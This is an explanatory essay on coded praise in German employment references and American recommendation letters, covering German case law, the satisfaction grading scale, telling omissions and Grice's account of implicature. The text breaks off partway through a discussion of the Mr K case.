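# Coded praise in German employment references and American recommendation letters, and what it means for honest AI

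## What German job references and American recommendation letters are

In a job reference or a letter of recommendation, someone who has employed or taught a person tells a stranger how good that person is. The stranger is usually deciding whether to hire, admit or interview them. German employers write a formal kind of reference called an *Arbeitszeugnis*, and American professors write letters of recommendation for students and younger colleagues. Writers in both traditions customarily give praise, and experienced readers have learned to allow for it.

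Some phrases that sound like praise are therefore criticism. When a German employer writes that a departing clerk did her work "zu unserer Zufriedenheit" (to our satisfaction), someone who knows only German would think the employer was content. A personnel manager would read it as a 4 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), according to *Appraisal of performance in references* (2015), a client note from the law firm Heuking. American letters can work the same way when a professor closes with "I recommend her". *Attitudes towards and impact of letters of recommendation for anesthesiology residency applicants* (Jn Pierre, Weber and Abramowicz, 2021) reports a survey that asked the people who run American training programmes in anesthesiology which words gave away a weak letter. The answers included "I recommend" without an adverb, which the article calls a red flag. This is thin evidence for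 how American readers in general react (62 of the 183 people contacted replied, 34 of those offered any weak words, and the article gives no count for this phrase), but it shows that some readers hold a plain recommendation against the candidate.

### The German reference

Employees in Germany have a legal right to a reference under section 109 of the Trade Code (*Gewerbeordnung*), which the employers' association vbw reprints in its guide *Arbeitszeugnisse ausstellen und beurteilen* (2025). When a job ends, the employee can demand a written reference that states at least what the work was and how long it lasted. A reference with only these facts is called a simple reference. The employee can also insist that it cover performance and conduct, which makes it a qualified reference (*qualifiziertes Arbeitszeugnis*). Coded praise appears only in qualified references, because simple ones contain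 no assessment of the employee. Employers long had to issue references on paper, but since 2025 they may issue them electronically if the employee consents and the employer adds a qualified digital signature, according to the law firm Littler's *Less red tape, more opportunity*.

In 2021 the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht, 2021) decided a case about a reference for a Mr D. The reference says that his quick grasp let him find good solutions to every problem that came up, and that he works fast, conscientiously and carefully. It also says that his output was good in quality and quantity even under deadline pressure, that he completed all his tasks "to our full satisfaction", that his behaviour towards superiors, colleagues and outsiders was exemplary, and that he is leaving at his own request. The phrase "to our full satisfaction" is the ordinary way of giving a middling grade,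 though a reader from abroad might think the reference describes an outstanding employee.

The employer gives the reference to the employee, addressed to nobody in particular, and the employee encloses it with job applications. The employee is therefore its first reader and chooses most of the later ones. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *9 AZR 386/10* (2011), the reference serves both to help prospective employers choose among applicants and to show the employee how the old employer rated their work. Heuking writes that the sentence with the overall appraisal is often the one that counts for personnel managers.

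German employees can read their references and challenge what they say. The employer chooses the wording and must do so as a benevolent and reasonable employer would. An employee cannot demand a different phrase merely because it sounds nicer, but can go to court to have an untrue or unclear reference corrected.

People do go to court over small differences in wording. In Bundesarbeitsgericht's *9 AZR 584/13* (2014), the claimant had worked for one year on the reception desk and in the office of a dental practice. By the time the case reached the federal court, the parties were arguing about a single word. She wanted "stets zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit" (*always* to our full satisfaction), while the practice would concede at most "to our full satisfaction". Two lower courts sided with her. More than three years after she had left the job, the federal court set their decision aside and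 sent the case back for a proper assessment of how well she had worked. In the case of Mr D, the labour court at first instance even wrote the text of a reference in its ruling.

### The American letter

In the United States, a student or job candidate asks a professor for a recommendation letter. The professor, who usually has no legal duty to agree, sends it directly to whoever will make the decision. Applicants usually have a right to see a copy, but many application forms invite them to waive that right, and advisers tell them to accept because refusing looks like doubt about what the professor will write. Most candidates therefore never read their letters and can hardly contest the wording or any omissions.

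In medicine, researchers have asked the people who read recommendation letters how they use them. After medical school, American doctors apply for a residency, several years of supervised hospital training. The director of each programme first decides whom to interview and later ranks the candidates. In the survey by Jn Pierre and colleagues, 33 of 62 respondents called letters moderately or very important for granting an interview, and 25 of 61 said the same about the ranking. For *Do Program Directors of Anesthesiology Residency Programs Interpret Narrative Letters of Recommendation* (2024), Pianello, Abouezzi and colleagues sent five real letters, with the names removed, to directors in three states. In about 71% of the responses, the director said that the letter would influence the offer of an interview, and in 56.5% that it would influence the ranking. Only ten directors took part,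 so the percentages are rough, but both studies suggest that letters matter more for getting an interview than for the ranking.

These readers also care who is writing. Of the 50 people who answered that question for Jn Pierre and colleagues, 49 expected at least one letter from an anesthesiologist, and 42 thought the writer's specialty moderately or very important. Jn Pierre and colleagues describe the letters as "a highly coded form of interprofessional communication". That description fits, since one member of a profession writes to another about an applicant who is not part of the exchange. A German employer has no such privacy, because the employee receives the reference.

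### Saying and conveying

The usual vocabulary for the gap between a writer's words and the writer's message comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice imagines someone asking how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank. The other speaker replies that the friend is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker has *said* only that the friend has not been to prison, but he has suggested more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of man who might steal. Grice calls this an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it and the hearer works out from what the speaker said or left out.

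Grice argues that hearers can do this because they assume speakers cooperate. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, does not say what he believes to be false or has no evidence for, keeps to the point, and is clear. Grice calls these rules maxims. When a speaker openly breaks one with no sign of refusing to cooperate, the hearer looks for a further thought that would make the remark cooperative.

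Grice's *Logic and Conversation* uses a reference as an example. A teacher writes a letter for a pupil, Mr X, who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter says only that Mr X has an excellent command of English and has attended tutorials regularly. The reader can infer that the teacher is willing to cooperate, since he chose to write, and that he could say more, since Mr X is his own pupil. The teacher also knows that the reader wants more than this. So he must want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, and the only plausible message is that Mr X is no good at philosophy.

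Somebody who had never seen a reference could reach the same conclusion without knowing any code, provided they knew what a philosophy job was. Both remarks about Mr X may also be true. German courts recognise the same pattern. A well-known example is the verb *sich bemühen*, to make an effort. In 2011 the Bundesarbeitsgericht, citing a ruling of 1960, said that if an employer writes that the employee made an effort but doesn't mention the result, the reader should take this as a reproach.

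"Zu unserer Zufriedenheit" works differently. Nobody could get from those three words to a grade of 4 by reasoning about what cooperative people do; one has to know the list. It helps to give the two readings separate names. The **literal meaning** of a sentence is what its words say to someone who knows only the language. Its **conventional meaning** is what it conveys to someone who also knows the practice. (Grice himself uses "conventional meaning" for what the words mean in the language, so for him the phrase covers what is here the literal meaning.)

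Words in a German reference can mean something quite different from what they mean in ordinary use. In a 2014 case about a dental receptionist, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (Federal Labour Court) held that "zufrieden" (satisfied) in a reference rates the work against what employers normally demand in a comparable job, rather than describing how the employer feels. Similarly, "always" only marks performance above what an employer could usually expect. An employee who "always" worked to the employer's full satisfaction may have made mistakes, because no employer can expect a worker to make none.

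The missing American adverb falls somewhere between Mr X's letter and the German grades. A reader can interpret it in Grice's way, by reasoning that the professor could easily have written "I recommend her without reservation", as plenty of other professors do, so she must have had a reason not to. But this argument depends on knowing what other professors write. Grice allows hearers to use background knowledge only if both sides have it and assume that the other does too. If the professor doesn't know that her colleagues use so many adverbs, her reader will infer something she didn't mean to imply.

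An **insider** is a reader who knows the convention behind a document, and an **outsider** is one who does not. German judges have settled that an insider's reading counts in a dispute. They acknowledge that references reach many people who do not all understand the language in the same way, but they adopt the standpoint of an unbiased employer who knows the occupation and the industry and gives a customary grading phrase its customary meaning. On the employers' side, IHK's *Arbeitszeugnis*, a leaflet from a chamber of industry and commerce, helps keep the custom going by advising firms to use the generally accepted reference language, even though they are in principle free to choose their own words.

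No court settles what the coded phrases in American letters mean, so some readers know the code better than others. Stone, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Education Research*, interviewed thirteen directors of neurology residencies about a related kind of document, the written evaluations that medical schools send with their students' applications. The directors reported that a keyword's meaning varies between schools and between evaluators, so a reader can know one school's usage well and still not understand another's.

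Grice also describes two adults talking in front of a child. One is deliberately obscure, hoping that the other adult will understand and the child will not. An employer who hides a criticism in a friendly-sounding reference puts the employee in the child's position, and the employee then carries a message meant for somebody else. Germans call such a phrase a secret code, and section 109 forbids it.

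### Lying, misleading and deceiving

People use "lie", "mislead" and "deceive" almost interchangeably, but the differences matter when discussing references. To lie is to say something you believe is false. To mislead is to convey something you believe is false without saying it. To deceive is to cause someone to hold a false belief, by any means.

Suppose a salesman beat his targets in his first year and missed them in the next three. A manager who writes that he beat them every year is lying. A manager who writes only that he beat them in his first year has written something true. If she means the reader to notice the gap, she is conveying a criticism, as Mr X's teacher does. If she hopes readers will assume that the other years went the same way, she is misleading them. *Logic and Conversation* distinguishes between flouting a maxim blatantly, so that the hearer notices and draws the conclusion,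 and violating it quietly, in which case the speaker "will be liable to mislead".

Deception depends on what the reader comes to believe. If the new employer already knows the sales figures, the manager's lie deceives nobody. But a recruiter in Chicago who takes "to our satisfaction" for a compliment now has a false belief, although the German employer said nothing false and was not thinking of Chicago. Many people would not call that deception unless the employer intended it. Whether intention is necessary matters here because people who write references for a living are aware that a few readers will not know the code. German judges mainly consider how the reader will understand the reference. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in 2011 that neither the wording nor an omission may give the reader a false impression, and that the writer's intention does not decide the matter.

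The central question about coded praise is what a sentence of praise asserts when its readers discount it. Suppose a professor calls a middling student "outstanding" because everyone on the committee knows to discount the word. If she asserts the literal meaning, she has lied, even though no insider is misled. If she asserts the conventional meaning, she has told the truth, but an outsider who takes the word literally will form a false belief. Even if she writes "I recommend her" and means exactly that, a reader who looks for adverbs such as "highly" will think less of the student than the professor does. An AI model that drafts the letter for her faces the same problem.

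## How German law requires references to be both true and kind

A German employer who overrates a middling worker breaks the law, whereas an American professor who calls a middling student outstanding does not. The Bundesarbeitsgericht, in its *Urteil vom 18. November 2014* (2014), treated a reference with an undeserved grade as untrue and therefore unlawful. German employers also have a legal duty to be kind. The courts have been reconciling these two duties since at least 1960, and their rules are fairly clear. But an employee who wants a kinder reference can sue, while a stranger who needs the truth will probably never learn that anything was wrong.

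### Section 109 and the three duties

The first paragraph of Section 109 of the Trade Code gives employees the right to a reference, simple or qualified. The second, which vbw reprints in its guide, requires clear and understandable wording and forbids features or phrases meant to convey something about the employee that the outward form or the wording does not show. The third used to ban electronic references. The vbw guide of May 2025 still prints that ban, although parliament had already lifted it through a law to cut red tape, the *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz* (2024), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt. The employee must agree before the employer uses the electronic form, as Schifffahrt und Technik's *Aktuelle Rechtsprechung* (2026) notes. Otherwise, the employee still gets a signed sheet of A4 on the firm's usual letterhead.

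Lawyers speak of three duties. The duty of truth requires everything in a reference to be accurate. The duty of benevolence requires the employer not to make the employee's career needlessly harder. Only the duty of clarity appears in section 109, as the rule in its second paragraph.

In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Urteil vom 27. April 2021* (2021), the case of the electrician Mr D, the judges derived the duty of truth from the role that references play in hiring. A false reference gives employers no basis for choosing among applicants. The government gave a similar reason in the bill that introduced Section 109, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Dritten Gesetzes zur Änderung der Gewerbeordnung und sonstiger gewerberechtlicher Vorschriften* (2002), writing that hiring employers had a legitimate interest in information as truthful as possible.

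The duty of benevolence is older than section 109. Lawyers usually trace it to a judgment of 26 November 1963 by the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), Germany's highest court for ordinary civil disputes. The labour courts, which hear employees' suits against employers, later adopted it. In a 2001 ruling reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, the Federal Labour Court required a reference to be true and also to show "reasonable benevolence" towards the employee. The reference must not make the employee's further career *unjustifiably* harder or, in the court's wording by 2014, *unnecessarily* harder. Under either wording, a reference may hurt someone's prospects if the truth requires it.

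An employer therefore has to show kindness by choosing which true things to include. The Federal Labour Court held in 1960 that a reference must contain every fact and judgement that matters for the overall assessment and would interest a new employer. According to the headnote in JUSLINE's *RS OGH 1960/7/23 5AZR560/58* (1960), an entry in an Austrian legal database, isolated incidents that are not typical of the employee, good or bad, do not belong in a reference. So an employer should not mention the one afternoon in eight years when a clerk shouted at a customer, or build the reference around one brilliant week.

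Sick leave follows a similar rule. Schifffahrt und Technik reports that employers may not normally mention it unless the absence was so long that it seriously affects the value of the appraisal. If someone was ill for eighteen months of a two-year job, a reference that left this out would mislead readers into thinking the appraisal covered two years of work. Employers also may not normally record who ended the employment and why, according to IHK's *Urteile Arbeitszeugnis A-Z*, a chamber of commerce's list of rulings. Mr D wanted his reference to say that he had left at his own request, but that line would have helped him. In a 1966 decision on the same list, the regional labour court in Hamm objected to a reference on an outside lawyer's letterhead. Every sentence in such a reference might be true, but readers would suspect that the employee had needed a lawyer to get it.

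Employers may decide which strengths to stress, but they may not omit praise that a reader expects, since the reader will take the omission as criticism. If references for cashiers normally mention honesty, a cashier's former employer cannot leave it out to be tactful. Employers have much less latitude in describing the job, and the description must be complete and exact.

None of this harms the new employer much. The overall grade is harder to word both truthfully and kindly, because the accepted phrases on the satisfaction scale stand for school grades. An employer who words a 3 more kindly is therefore giving a 2.

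### The receptionist's missing word

The dental receptionist whose case reached the federal judges in 2014 wanted a grade of 2 in her reference. She had made appointments, kept patients' records, written invoices and drawn up rotas before resigning, and three months later she had to remind the practice about the reference. She said her work had been flawless and she had introduced several improvements. The practice said she had made numerous mistakes and done nothing above average. They disagreed over the word *stets* (always), which makes the difference between a 2 and a 3.

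The regional labour court of Berlin-Brandenburg began with the established rule that an employee who wants an above-average grade must describe above-average work and, if the employer disputes it, prove it. But it also relied on two studies in which most references carried a good or very good grade. It reasoned that if most people get a 2, then a 2 is average, and the practice had to prove that the receptionist was worse than that. She won because the practice could not prove it.

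The Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected this reading of "average". For the purpose of proof, average work is work that earns the middle grade, even if employers usually give a different one. The judges cited the definitions German schools have used since 1968, in which "satisfactory" means that the work generally meets the requirements and "good" that it fully meets them. A receptionist who does what employers can normally expect of receptionists has earned a 3, even if every other practice gives its receptionists a 2. Section 109 entitles her to a reference that matches her performance, whether or not that reference is good.

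The court still uses surveys to find out what readers understand by a phrase, as it did in 2003 with a study by Weuster and Scheer. A survey can show that personnel managers read "to our full satisfaction" as a 3, though not how well one receptionist worked. The judges in the receptionist's case also considered whether "full satisfaction" might have slipped into the lower half of the scale because employers had begun to use a grade above the existing top one. The receptionist had not claimed this, and the judges saw no sign of it. They added that nobody needed *allervollste* (the very fullest) satisfaction, which would offend any feeling for language.

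The studies were also weak evidence. Neither side had submitted them, and they were not in the court's file. In the larger study, researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg had read 802 references that employees of the temporary-work agency Manpower had brought from earlier jobs. About 13 of those came from health and care, a sector with some 5.2 million workers. The lower court had not established which industries the references in the smaller study came from. The judges then said that better studies would not have helped the receptionist either. The duty of truth governs the whole law of references, and an employer has to be benevolent only as far as the truth allows.

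The judges next considered the usual explanation for all the 2s. Legal commentators had suggested that employers wrote courtesy references, with better grades than the performance deserved, to avoid the cost and trouble of a lawsuit. One article called these grades *Kuschelnoten*, or cuddle grades. The judges said that some employers might understandably want to avoid a tiresome dispute. But a final grade that does not match the work is untrue and unlawful, and nobody has a legal duty to join an unlawful practice. Generous grades for average workers also put those who earned a 2 at a disadvantage.

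The court's reasoning is convincing about truth but less convincing about what happens to the employee. Personnel managers compare applicants with one another, so if nearly all of them have a 2, an honest 3 looks like a warning, even though the court defines it as the middle grade. The judges did not address this point directly, but their position implies that an applicant must accept the disadvantage, because her employer could remove it only by writing something false too.

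The receptionist could still win. The regional court had never examined whether she had shown that her work was good, so it now had to do so, and the practice would need to answer only if she had. It helped her that the practice had paid her a bonus on top of her contractual salary, which it would have to explain if it really thought her work merely average. It also helped that the judges wanted the lower court to consider whether the original reference expressed the practice's disappointment that she had resigned, because an employer has some latitude in grading but exceeds it if irrelevant motives guide the grade.

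The Federal Labour Court held on 14 October 2003 that the employer bears the burden of proof for a grade worse than a 3, the middle grade. The headnote of 1960 already required the employer to prove the facts behind its assessment. Since an employee needs evidence to get better than a 3, a 3 is the result when neither side can prove anything. This raises some grades even where nobody is being generous. A manager who spent two years quietly correcting a bad clerk's mistakes without keeping a record will find it hard to defend the 5 that the clerk deserves. The clerk may then leave with a 3, the same grade as a colleague who did everything the job demanded.

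### Thanks, regrets and school grades

Many German references end with a few sentences in which the employer thanks the employee, regrets the departure and sends good wishes. Applicants worry, with some reason, that readers will notice if these are missing. Employees have repeatedly sued for them and mostly lost. In the 2001 case reported by Haufe, the claimant had already won a reference covering her conduct and performance, and she now wanted closing sentences too. The judges held that such sentences were not part of the assessment the employer owed her, and they found no other ground for her claim.

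The court confirmed this on 11 December 2012, in the case of a former DIY store manager. His reference closed with good wishes for the future, and he also wanted the employer to thank him for their years of working together. The judges held that thanks and good wishes express the employer's personal feelings. An employee who dislikes the closing line can demand a reference without it, but not a warmer version.

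Some lower courts still tried to get around this. The regional labour court in Düsseldorf relied on the duty of benevolence to order an employer to thank a departing employee and wish him well. The Federal Labour Court overturned that order on 25 January 2022. It held that the employer's constitutional freedom of opinion, which includes the freedom not to express a feeling, outweighed the employee's interest in his career. It reasoned that a closing line gives the next employer no further information about performance or conduct.

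That last claim is debatable, because readers who expect a thank-you may well draw conclusions when there is none. The court's distinction makes more sense if it is about sincerity. "Satisfaction" in a reference is a technical grade that a judge can check against the work, but gratitude is a feeling, and a court that ordered an employer to express it might be ordering a false statement.

However, an employer that has included thanks in a reference cannot always remove them later. On 6 June 2023 the same court decided a case in which a woman had twice asked for corrections to her reference. The first two versions contained thanks and good wishes, but the employer dropped them from the third. German law forbids employers to penalise employees for exercising their rights, and the judges held that this protection continues after the job has ended. They did not accept the employer's change of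 mood after her complaints as a good reason for leaving out the closing sentences, and the employer had to restore them.

Mr D's employer, a maker of washing and personal-care products, avoided praise in a different way. After he had worked there for nearly ten years as an electrician, it gave him a reference that resembled a school report. He got "good" for his pace of work, "very good" for his behaviour towards superiors, and "satisfactory" for punctuality, hygiene, most other things and overall. Mr D complained that the grades were wrong and that such an unusual format could make a bad impression. He asked the courts to order a reference in friendly prose that mentioned his quick grasp, preferably with "always" before "to our full satisfaction" but otherwise without it.

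The Bundesarbeitsgericht held that a table of this kind normally does not meet the employer's obligation, even though an outsider would understand "satisfactory" in a table more easily than the coded phrase "to our full satisfaction". A new employer wants to know which qualities mattered most in the job, and a long list of equally weighted items hides that. Mr D's report graded his pace and hygiene but did not show whether either was important to his work. The judges also thought the table gave a false impression of precision. A school measures pupils against a curriculum and usually has written tests to support its marks, but an employer normally has neither. They added that employers must write references in prose whether or not businesses still customarily do so.

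IHK's *Merkblatt Arbeitszeugnis*, a chamber of commerce leaflet for firms, says that reference phrases translate rather well into school grades, but warns that a reference can't take the form of a school report. It is a little odd that an employer must put its judgement into prose when the reader then turns part of that prose back into a grade. The judges' point about weighting is a sound reason to include sentences about Mr D's strengths as an electrician, but a weaker reason to keep the overall grade in code, since an employer could write individual prose and end it with the word "satisfactory". Mr D's case did not decide whether that would be acceptable.

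### When the next employer relies on a false reference

An employer who writes an untrue reference can have to pay for it. Under the German Civil Code, anyone who deliberately harms another person in a way that offends against good morals must pay for the damage. This rule covers an employer who knowingly recommends a thief for a job handling money and accepts that the new firm may lose money as a result.

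In 1979 the Federal Court of Justice extended liability to an employer who had been honest when writing a reference. In the typical case, a firm gives a departing bookkeeper a good reference and only later finds out that he had embezzled from it. The firm neither withdraws the reference nor warns anyone, and the bookkeeper uses it to get a similar job elsewhere, where he embezzles again. The court held that an employer must warn a particular firm if it discovers that the reference is grossly wrong and that the firm is in danger because it trusts the reference. The former employer in the 1979 case had to pay 100,000 marks in damages.

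The ruling limits how kind a reference may be. An employer cannot leave out a bookkeeper's embezzlement as an untypical lapse, even if it happened only once, because it bears directly on the central duties of the job. The duty of truth can also continue after the reference is signed. An employer who made an honest mistake becomes liable for damages if they learn the facts, know who is relying on the reference and keep silent.

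German law gives little help to a firm that hired an average worker because the reference gave them a 2. Such a reference is unlawful, but hardly "grossly wrong" in the sense of the embezzlement case. The new firm would also have to find out what the old one really thought, show that it would not have hired the person on a 3, and put a figure on the harm, which is usually difficult for faults like slow filing.

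### Why the employer leans towards praise

Suppose a manager has to write a reference for an average clerk. If she gives the clerk a 3, the clerk will read it and may complain. The employer would probably win in court, because the clerk would have to prove that the work was better than that. But in a German labour court of first instance, each side pays its own lawyer whoever wins, and someone in the firm has to find the old files and remember what happened. The dental practice won in the highest labour court, but the case then went back to Berlin for another hearing.

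If the manager writes a 2, the clerk is pleased and the matter is over. The next employer will almost never find out, and if it does, it will struggle to sue.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly the costs favor inflated grades. If one employee in twenty goes to court over a 3, and each dispute costs the firm €3,000 in fees and staff time, an honest 3 costs €150 on average. If the worst result of an undeserved 2 is a damages award of €50,000, about what 100,000 marks came to when Germany adopted the euro, more than three in a thousand undeserved 2s would have to lead to such an award before the honest grade became cheaper. The real risk must be far smaller for an ordinary clerk who has stolen nothing.

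The people harmed by an inflated grade have no practical way to stop it. A clerk who earned a 2 competes with others who were given one they did not earn, but she cannot sue their employers over it. The inflated grade harms the new employer, and it also harms everyone else who reads references by making other references a little less useful.

It is less certain how far this explains the grades employers give. The evidence in the 2014 judgment is a statement by personnel managers about their own motives, which the judges took from a law journal article. Managers may prefer to blame lawsuits when they also dislike telling people that their work was average. Some may also misread the law. The judges quoted a remark that employers take the duty of benevolence too far, and a manager who believes that kindness requires a grade of 2 will not feel that she is writing anything untrue.

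Good faith can also bind an employer to its earlier assessments of the same employee, according to a 2005 ruling that the Bundesarbeitsgericht cited in the receptionist's case. A manager who gives an employee a 2 halfway through the job, perhaps as motivation, may have to explain what changed if she later wants to write a 3.

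## How praise is turned into a grade in German references

A German manager who has decided on a grade usually expresses it by picking from a short series of near-identical sentences, all reporting that someone completed their tasks to some degree of satisfaction. IHK Nürnberg's *Das Arbeitszeugnis* (2020), a chamber of commerce leaflet for firms, contains six of them. Two lists, Universität Hohenheim's *Zeugnissprache* and Universität Konstanz's *Zeugnisformulierungen*, each add another. Together these sentences make up the satisfaction scale, which is graded as in German schools, where 1 is the best and 6 the worst.

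| German wording | English translation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| stets zu unserer vollsten Zufriedenheit | always to our fullest satisfaction | 1 (very good) |
| stets zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit | always to our full satisfaction | 2 (good) |
| zu unserer vollsten Zufriedenheit | to our fullest satisfaction | 2 (good) |
| zu unserer vollen Zufriedenheit | to our full satisfaction | 3 (satisfactory) |
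| stets zu unserer Zufriedenheit | always to our satisfaction | 3 (satisfactory) |
| zu unserer Zufriedenheit | to our satisfaction | 4 (sufficient) |
| im Großen und Ganzen zu unserer Zufriedenheit | by and large to our satisfaction | 5 (deficient) |
| hat sich bemüht, … zu unserer Zufriedenheit zu erledigen | made an effort to complete … to our satisfaction | 6 (inadequate) |

The grade depends mostly on two words. *Voll* (full) and its superlative *vollst* set the strength of the praise, and *stets* (always) sets its constancy. The first six rows fit a simple formula, though it does not appear in the lists. The number starts at 4, the grade for bare satisfaction, and falls by one for "full" or two for "fullest", then by one more for "always". "Always to our full satisfaction" comes to 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and only "fullest" together with "always" gives a 1. Grades worse than 4 are signalled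 differently. "By and large" implies exceptions, and in the bottom row the employee is only said to have tried.

"Fullest" is odd German, since something full can't get any fuller. In the dental receptionist's case of 2014, the Bundesarbeitsgericht called it a coinage but accepted it as the mark of the top grade. The judges also named *immer* (always) and *durchgehend* (throughout) as substitutes for *stets*. They called the time element particularly important for the appraisal because the employer uses it to describe how steady the work was.

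One excellent year is therefore not enough for a 2. In *1 Sa 55/15* (2015), the regional labour court in Nuremberg held that one very good year did not justify an above-average grade for a job that had lasted more than three years, even though the employer had confirmed the very good work and paid a bonus for it. Writers who want to give a 2 tend to repeat words like "always" throughout the reference. One version of the reference for the electrician Mr D, in the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *9 AZR 262/20* (2021), has "always" or "at all times" in four sentences.

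In the table, saying that a worker satisfied his employer by and large means that his performance was deficient. This makes sense if "satisfaction" is an objective rating, as the judges in the receptionist's case took it to be, and not a feeling. They contrasted that standard with dismissal law, under which courts measure employees by what they individually can do. A slow clerk who does his best may therefore have broken no duty to his employer and still earn only a 4.

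In *Arbeitszeugnisse*, an article on how coded phrases arose in references, Presch (1980) argued that coding gives words a specialised meaning and makes them ambiguous, and explained this as an expression of social conflict. The conflict is visible in the grading scale, since the employee wants praise and the next employer wants a ranking. The writer can partly satisfy both by praising everyone in different amounts.

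### Where the decoders disagree

The grading scale is the most settled part of reference language, but guides for employees sometimes get it wrong. *Gute Bewertung? Arbeitszeugnis*, an article in the newspaper Volksstimme written with help from the careers network Xing, gave the plain "zu unserer Zufriedenheit" a 3, meaning average at best, and added that a better grade would need "stets" and "vollsten".

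Nearly everyone else reads "to our satisfaction" as a 4, including the law firm Heuking, the chamber in Nuremberg and both universities. The federal judges did not grade it in 2014, but they graded "*always* to our satisfaction" as a 3, so the version without "always" must be lower. The 4 is much better supported. Mistaking it for a 3 could hurt an employee, because she may think she has to prove good work to get a better grade, when in fact her employer would have to justify the 4.

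The lists agree less on sentences other than the overall one. The chamber in Nuremberg grades "his conduct was *einwandfrei*" (beyond reproach) as a 3. Universität Hohenheim, whose list comes from a 2009 guide by Barbara Frey and Günter Wörl, uses the same word in its model sentences for a 2, a 3 and, with "on the whole" added, a 4. Someone who "made an effort" to get on with colleagues gets a 6 in Nuremberg and a 5 in Hohenheim. The differences are not large, but the lists don't support reading such sentences as exact marks.

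The overall sentence has better evidence behind it, from a study by Weuster and Scheer, who also wrote a standard handbook of text blocks for references. The devices below have had no comparable study in court. Federal judges have endorsed some of them, and others rest on claims repeated in handbooks and on websites.

### Criticism by other means

The best-established device is telling omission, which German lawyers call *beredtes Schweigen* (eloquent silence). In 2008 the federal court decided the case of a newspaper editor who wanted the reference to mention the ability to work under stress. According to the headnote, reproduced in Fladung and Walk (2008), if references in an occupation or industry customarily mention a certain quality, leaving it out is normally a hidden hint that the employee was below average in it, or average at best. The employee can then demand a reference that fills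 the gap.

The rule applies only where there is such a custom. Anyone would expect a letter about a philosopher to mention philosophy, but you have to know the newspaper business to notice that a reference doesn't mention stress. The court can call an expert to find out what the custom is.

Hiring employers are also legally expected to notice what a reference leaves out. According to *Arbeitswelt 2.0*, an article for employment lawyers by Laskawy and Lomb (2014), a firm that sues over a false reference can lose part of its compensation if it should have seen the warning, such as a cashier's reference that doesn't mention honesty.

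The federal court has also accepted, in its 1960 and 2011 rulings on *sich bemühen* ("to make an effort"), that praise for effort implies a lack of results, but only where the reference doesn't mention the outcome. The lists tend to omit that condition. For example, "She made great efforts to win new customers and doubled their number" is still praise. Volksstimme reported that Xing regards the verb as almost always negative. That is probably true of actual references, since few people who succeeded are praised for trying.

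Several less famous phrases are based on the same idea. According to the chamber in Nuremberg, a worker described as "always willing" to finish on time missed deadlines, and one said to have applied himself "within the limits of his abilities" worked hard but achieved little. Volksstimme's guide treats "worked with commitment and interest" as a possible sign of poor results. Neither publication cites a court decision for these readings, but they fit the reasoning of the 1960 ruling.

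The claim that double negation lowers the grade has weaker support. In ordinary German, as in English, a "not insignificant" turnover is quite a large one, but the chamber in Nuremberg reads the phrase in a reference as meaning that the turnover was not significant either. Laskawy and Lomb agree that two negatives lower the grade, but their source is a website about references. Their own example is easier to accept, because an employer who writes that someone's conduct "gave no cause for complaint" could have written "exemplary". A reader can conclude that the conduct fell short of that, much as Grice's reader did with Mr X. The chamber's reading is harder to justify because it reverses what the words normally convey.

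Praise of the trivial works similarly to Mr X's letter. If an employer praises a salesman's punctuality but doesn't mention his sales, the reader wonders about the sales. The chamber in Nuremberg lists this as a form of hidden criticism, along with listing minor duties before major ones. Volksstimme's guide also includes "he completed his tasks independently", because it considers independence a basic requirement. None of these publications cites a ruling on the point.

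Praise for something trivial can reasonably be read as criticism if the reference leaves out something important, but some lists treat the trivial praise itself as criticism. Laskawy and Lomb write that mentioning punctuality counts against an employee. On the next page they write that employers must always mention diligence, punctuality and honesty together, because leaving out honesty suggests theft or lying. An employer who follows this advice has to mention punctuality, even though they say it counts against the employee.

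One kind of telling omission is leaving a group out of the conduct sentence. Writers usually describe conduct towards superiors, colleagues and, if the job involves them, customers. The chamber in Nuremberg takes a mention of colleagues alone as a sign of trouble with superiors. According to Volksstimme's guide, mentioning only superiors and colleagues may indicate trouble with customers or outside partners. The 2008 rule ought to cover these omissions wherever writers customarily name the missing group, though neither the chamber nor the guide cites it.

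The meaning of an omission can also depend on the job. In *10 Sa 815/15*, a case before the regional labour court in Munich, a man who had worked for foreign forces stationed in Germany had received a 2 for performance, and his conduct towards "superiors and colleagues" was described as *einwandfrei*. Under Xing's decoder, the failure to mention customers could suggest a problem, but he may not have had any customers.

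A lukewarm closing line is the most disputed device. The chamber in Nuremberg grades these lines by how much regret they express. If the firm "extraordinarily" regrets the departure and gives thanks for "always outstanding" cooperation, it wanted to keep the employee. If it thanks them for "striving" for good performance, it is glad they are leaving. On Hohenheim's list, regret with thanks is at least a 3, and good wishes alone are a 5.

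The courts have been more relaxed, as the federal rulings on thanks and regrets show. The Nuremberg judges held in 2015 that thanks and good wishes without regret are not negative in an average reference. But the federal court has recognised that a closing line can do harm if it contradicts the rest. Laskawy and Lomb explain that an employee can have a closing line that devalues the appraisal removed, but not rewritten. The lists are probably a better guide than the rulings to what a suspicious personnel manager will think, but the Nuremberg ruling is a good reason for that manager to be less suspicious.

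### Mr K and the code that was not there

When "to our satisfaction" stands for a grade of 4, it looks very much like the kind of phrase that section 109 forbids. But in its ruling of 15 November 2011 on a Mr K, the Bundesarbeitsgericht explained how courts should read references, and its explanation allows for the grading scale.

Mr K worked in his employer's competence centre for SAP business software from April 2004 until February 2007, when the employer dismissed him for operational reasons. In a friendly reference, the employer wrote that it had "come to know" him (*kennen gelernt*) as a very interested and highly motivated employee who always showed great commitment. The employer added that he had been willing at any time to work beyond normal hours and had done his tasks "always to our full satisfaction", a phrase that stands for a grade of 2.

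Mr K believed that *kennen gelernt* ("come to know") was a code, and that an employer who wrote of having come to know someone as motivated always meant that the person was not. He wanted the sentence to begin "Mr K. *was* a very interested and highly motivated employee". He had also asked for other changes, including a warmer closing line, but after losing in two Cologne courts he took only this sentence to the federal judges.

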